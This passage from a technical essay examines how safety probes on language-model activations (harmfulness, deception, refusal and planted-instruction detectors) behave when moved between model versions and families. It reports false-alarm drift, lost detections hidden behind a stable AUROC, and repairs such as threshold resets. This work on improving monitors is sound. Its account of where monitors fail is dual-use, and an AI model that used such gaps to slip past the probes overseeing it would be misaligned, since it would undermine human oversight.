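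A probe may fail partly because it detects something simpler than harm. A classifier that used only the characters of the prompt scored 0.64 on OR-Bench, close to the 0.67 of the probe in Llama-3.1-8B. Deception probes have a similar weakness. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes scored an AUROC near 1.0 whether or not the deception in the examples had been verified. They apparently detect the deceptive system prompt, regardless of what the model does in response.

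*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) reports that harmfulness probes fitted on English also get worse in languages with less training data when the harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones. Even a perfect map would carry all these faults into the next model.

### Moving a probe between versions of one model

Versions of one model usually have activations of the same width and in roughly the same coordinates, so researchers often apply the old probe unchanged. This amounts to using the identity matrix as the reverse map, with zero offset.

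A safety probe carried to another model works well for ranking prompts. Tsatsos moved probes from base models to their instruction-tuned versions and to versions trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. However, at their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the reasoning models.

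Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this directly. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and kept both fixed when they replaced the model with a later public version. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one, while no AUROC changed by more than 0.006. Here are six of the tests.

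| Update | False alarms, as a multiple of the old rate | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 77%, 84% | 0.981, 0.981 |
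| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |

The false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% in the worst case. The failure in the last row is more dangerous, since the probe lost half its detections while its AUROC barely changed. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the probe's training prompts, so unfamiliar text can't be the cause. Some updates also changed the chat template or system text, and Shire and Kim don't separate the effect of those changes from that of the new weights.

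Most of the change in false alarms came from changes in the mean and spread of the scores. Shire and Kim shifted and rescaled the old scores of harmless prompts to match the mean and standard deviation of the new ones, then counted how many crossed the threshold. In 90% of 63 tests, this reproduced the change to within a factor of 1.5.

A probe's rankings can also get worse when it is carried to another model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, personal information and requests a model should refuse. Storing the weights at lower precision did little harm, but fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. For harmfulness, the median loss over all updates was only 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points in the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate, much as expected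 from the normal curves. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found a drop of 8.1 points on XSTest after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 256 refusal examples.

The direction of the move may matter too. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) reports that probes for harmful responses had AUROCs of 0.94 in Mistral's instruct model and 1.00 in Llama's, but only 0.72 and 0.70 in the corresponding base models. Perhaps a probe trained after safety training relies on features that are weak in the base model, whereas Tsatsos's probes relied on features that the later versions kept. The two experiments also used different kinds of text, so this is only a guess.

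### Moving a probe between model families

Kim and Han ran one of the better tests of a safety probe across model families. They trained a refusal probe on four models and applied it to a fifth through 300 shared reference prompts. On new requests from the training benchmark, the probe's average AUROC was 0.95 when the target was one of the four models other than Gemma. On JailbreakBench, its AUROC was 0.90 with Phi as the target but only 0.70 with Mistral and 0.68 with Gemma. Without scores on the same requests from probes trained directly on the target models, we can't say how much of the drop came from the transfer.

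Their toxicity probe had an AUROC of 0.99 or 1.00 in every model except Gemma, though it may only have distinguished online comments from news articles. A toxicity probe carried between Gemma and Qwen through a general-text map was right only 64% of the time in the small forum project on general and task-specific maps.

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) tested deception probes across Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B, using 48 neutral prompts as reference points. A probe trained on one model's lies had an average AUROC of 0.93 on another's when both models got the same role-play instructions, and 0.82 when the second model was lying in a bluffing game. None of the reference prompts involved a lie, so they were far from the test data, but the lies covered only 24 facts.

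The prompts that asked for lies were also longer than the honest ones. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length, AUROC remained high for transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2, at 0.87 to 0.90, but dropped from 0.96 to near 0 for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3. An AUROC near 0 means the probe ranked almost every honest answer above almost every lie. Nyoma couldn't tell whether the difference in length had produced the original result or the padding had disturbed Phi-3, so this pair provides only weak evidence about whether the probe transfers.

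*Hidden in Memory* (2026) also used rotation to transfer a detector for instructions planted in a model's memory between families, with AUROCs mostly between 0.74 and 0.85. Oozeer and colleagues transferred steering vectors for refusal and backdoors, but these have no threshold that could fail to transfer. None of these results includes the false-alarm rate of a threshold set in one family and used in another.

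### Whether to transfer a probe or train a new one

Transferring a probe makes the most sense when nobody can label data for the new model. The labelled texts may be private or too dangerous to share, while the probe is a list of numbers that can be shared without them. Sometimes the labels apply only to the old model. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what information the model has, and researchers may have obtained their examples from a model they trained to lie. The same texts might not put the new model in a comparable state.

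Harmfulness is different because the label depends only on the text. Anyone who has the labelled prompts can run them through the new model and train a native probe the same day. This may take less computation than the transfer. Tsatsos trained on 450 prompts and Shire and Kim on 3,200, while Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 texts through both models to fit their maps. Kim and Han's 300 reference prompts take less computation, but the saving is hardly enough to justify a worse detector.

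A native probe usually does better than a transferred one. On XSTest, the native probe had a higher AUROC in all eight of the later versions that Tsatsos tested, by 0.006 to 0.033, and on OR-Bench it did in seven of the eight. The exception was the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the transferred probe scored 0.763 and the native probe 0.735. Both probes were trained on XSTest, so a native probe can apparently pick up more that is peculiar to its training set. But it has no map error, and its owner can retrain it on better data.

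A safety probe is meant to detect rare dangerous inputs, but a map fitted on encyclopedia articles or trivia is fitted on few examples like them. If all the fitting texts are harmless, a probe carried through a ridge map copies only how the old probe's scores differ among harmless texts, so it may not respond to a plan for an attack.

So I'd expect a transferred probe to be most useful as a stopgap, or as a second opinion.

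A company could run the carried probe from the first day while collecting labels for a native probe, and later examine the requests on which the two disagree.

### Repairing a transferred probe

Resetting the threshold is the best-tested repair. Shire and Kim scored 1,000 harmless prompts in the updated model and moved the threshold to roughly the tenth-highest score. In all nine tests in their first group, this brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. A single reset is less exact than the average because only about ten prompts score above the threshold. Its true false-alarm rate will typically be off by about a third, or by about a seventh if 5,000 prompts are scored.

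The prompts used to set the threshold also have to resemble those the probe will be used on. Live traffic does, but it includes harmful requests, which raise the threshold. If 5% of requests are harmful and the threshold flags the top 1% of all requests, the transferred probe with a d' of 2 catches 17% of the harmful ones. It would catch 37% if the threshold flagged 1% of harmless requests instead. That is the most this probe can catch at a 1% false-alarm rate, because no threshold can restore the separation lost in the transfer.

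Shire and Kim offer a cheap way to find out whether a reset is needed. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the harmless prompts' scores, before and after the update, they estimate the change in false alarms as

[1 − Φ((t − μ_new)/σ_new)] / [1 − Φ((t − μ_old)/σ_old)]

where t is the threshold, and give a warning if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. This caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had really doubled or halved and wrongly warned in 10% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. The same calculation should work for a probe carried between families, but that remains to be tested.

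Refitting the map is a partial remedy. Duan fitted maps from fine-tuned models back to the originals on unlabelled prompts, and these maps repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the harmfulness probes did return to their original AUROC of about 0.95. Shire and Kim also checked whether the probe's threshold still worked. Their ridge maps, fitted on stored harmless prompts, preserved AUROC but left the false-alarm rate off its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. Rotations missed the target by that much in 13 of the 27.

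Shrinkage may be one reason a probe's old threshold works differently on another model. Suppose a ridge map preserves the average harmless score but pulls every score 20% of the way towards that average. The ranking stays the same, but with a d' of 2, false alarms at the old threshold fall from 1% to 0.2% and detections from 37% to 18%. Whoever refits a map should therefore reset the threshold afterwards.

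Fitting the map on broader data ought to help with unfamiliar requests. For a safety probe, that data should include dangerous texts, which don't need labels for fitting the map. Armstrong and colleagues' pooled map supports using broader data, but they judged it by R². There seems to be no experiment that adds dangerous texts to the fitting data and measures how much a safety probe improves.

Using the transferred probe to choose which texts people label for training a native probe is also still a proposal. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful. A random sample of 1,000 would contain one of them on average, while the probe with a d' of 2 would flag about 1,040 requests, including 37 harmful ones. The native probe might then learn only from the kinds of harm the transferred probe could already detect, so people should also label some requests that the transferred probe scored low.

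With a few labels in hand, one could also train the native probe's weights w by minimising

classification error + μ‖w − Nᵀw_A‖²

where μ now sets how strongly the weights stay near those of the transferred probe. As labels accumulate, they outweigh the penalty. Duan had planned to try repairs with a few labels, but by the chosen criterion the unlabelled map was always enough.

The last proposal is to flag requests on which the map has little to go on. If X holds the target activations of the fitting texts, with their mean m_B subtracted, a suitable measure is

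(h_B − m_B)ᵀ (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ (h_B − m_B)

which is large when an activation lies far out in a direction where the fitting texts hardly varied. In the earlier example with two coordinates, where the fitting texts lay close to a line, the input at right angles to it scores 6.9 with λ = 0.1. The same direction contributes about 0.002 to the score of a typical fitting text.

A system could send flagged requests to a slower check, such as a second model that reads the text. That check would probably receive too many requests, because code, poetry and Czech may all lie far from the fitting data without being dangerous. Shire and Kim had a related problem when they tested for any change in the distribution of scores on harmless text. Their test raised an alarm in nearly half of the cases where the threshold was still fine. A low value also doesn't show that a request is safe, because a probe can be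 wrong about texts that the map handles perfectly.
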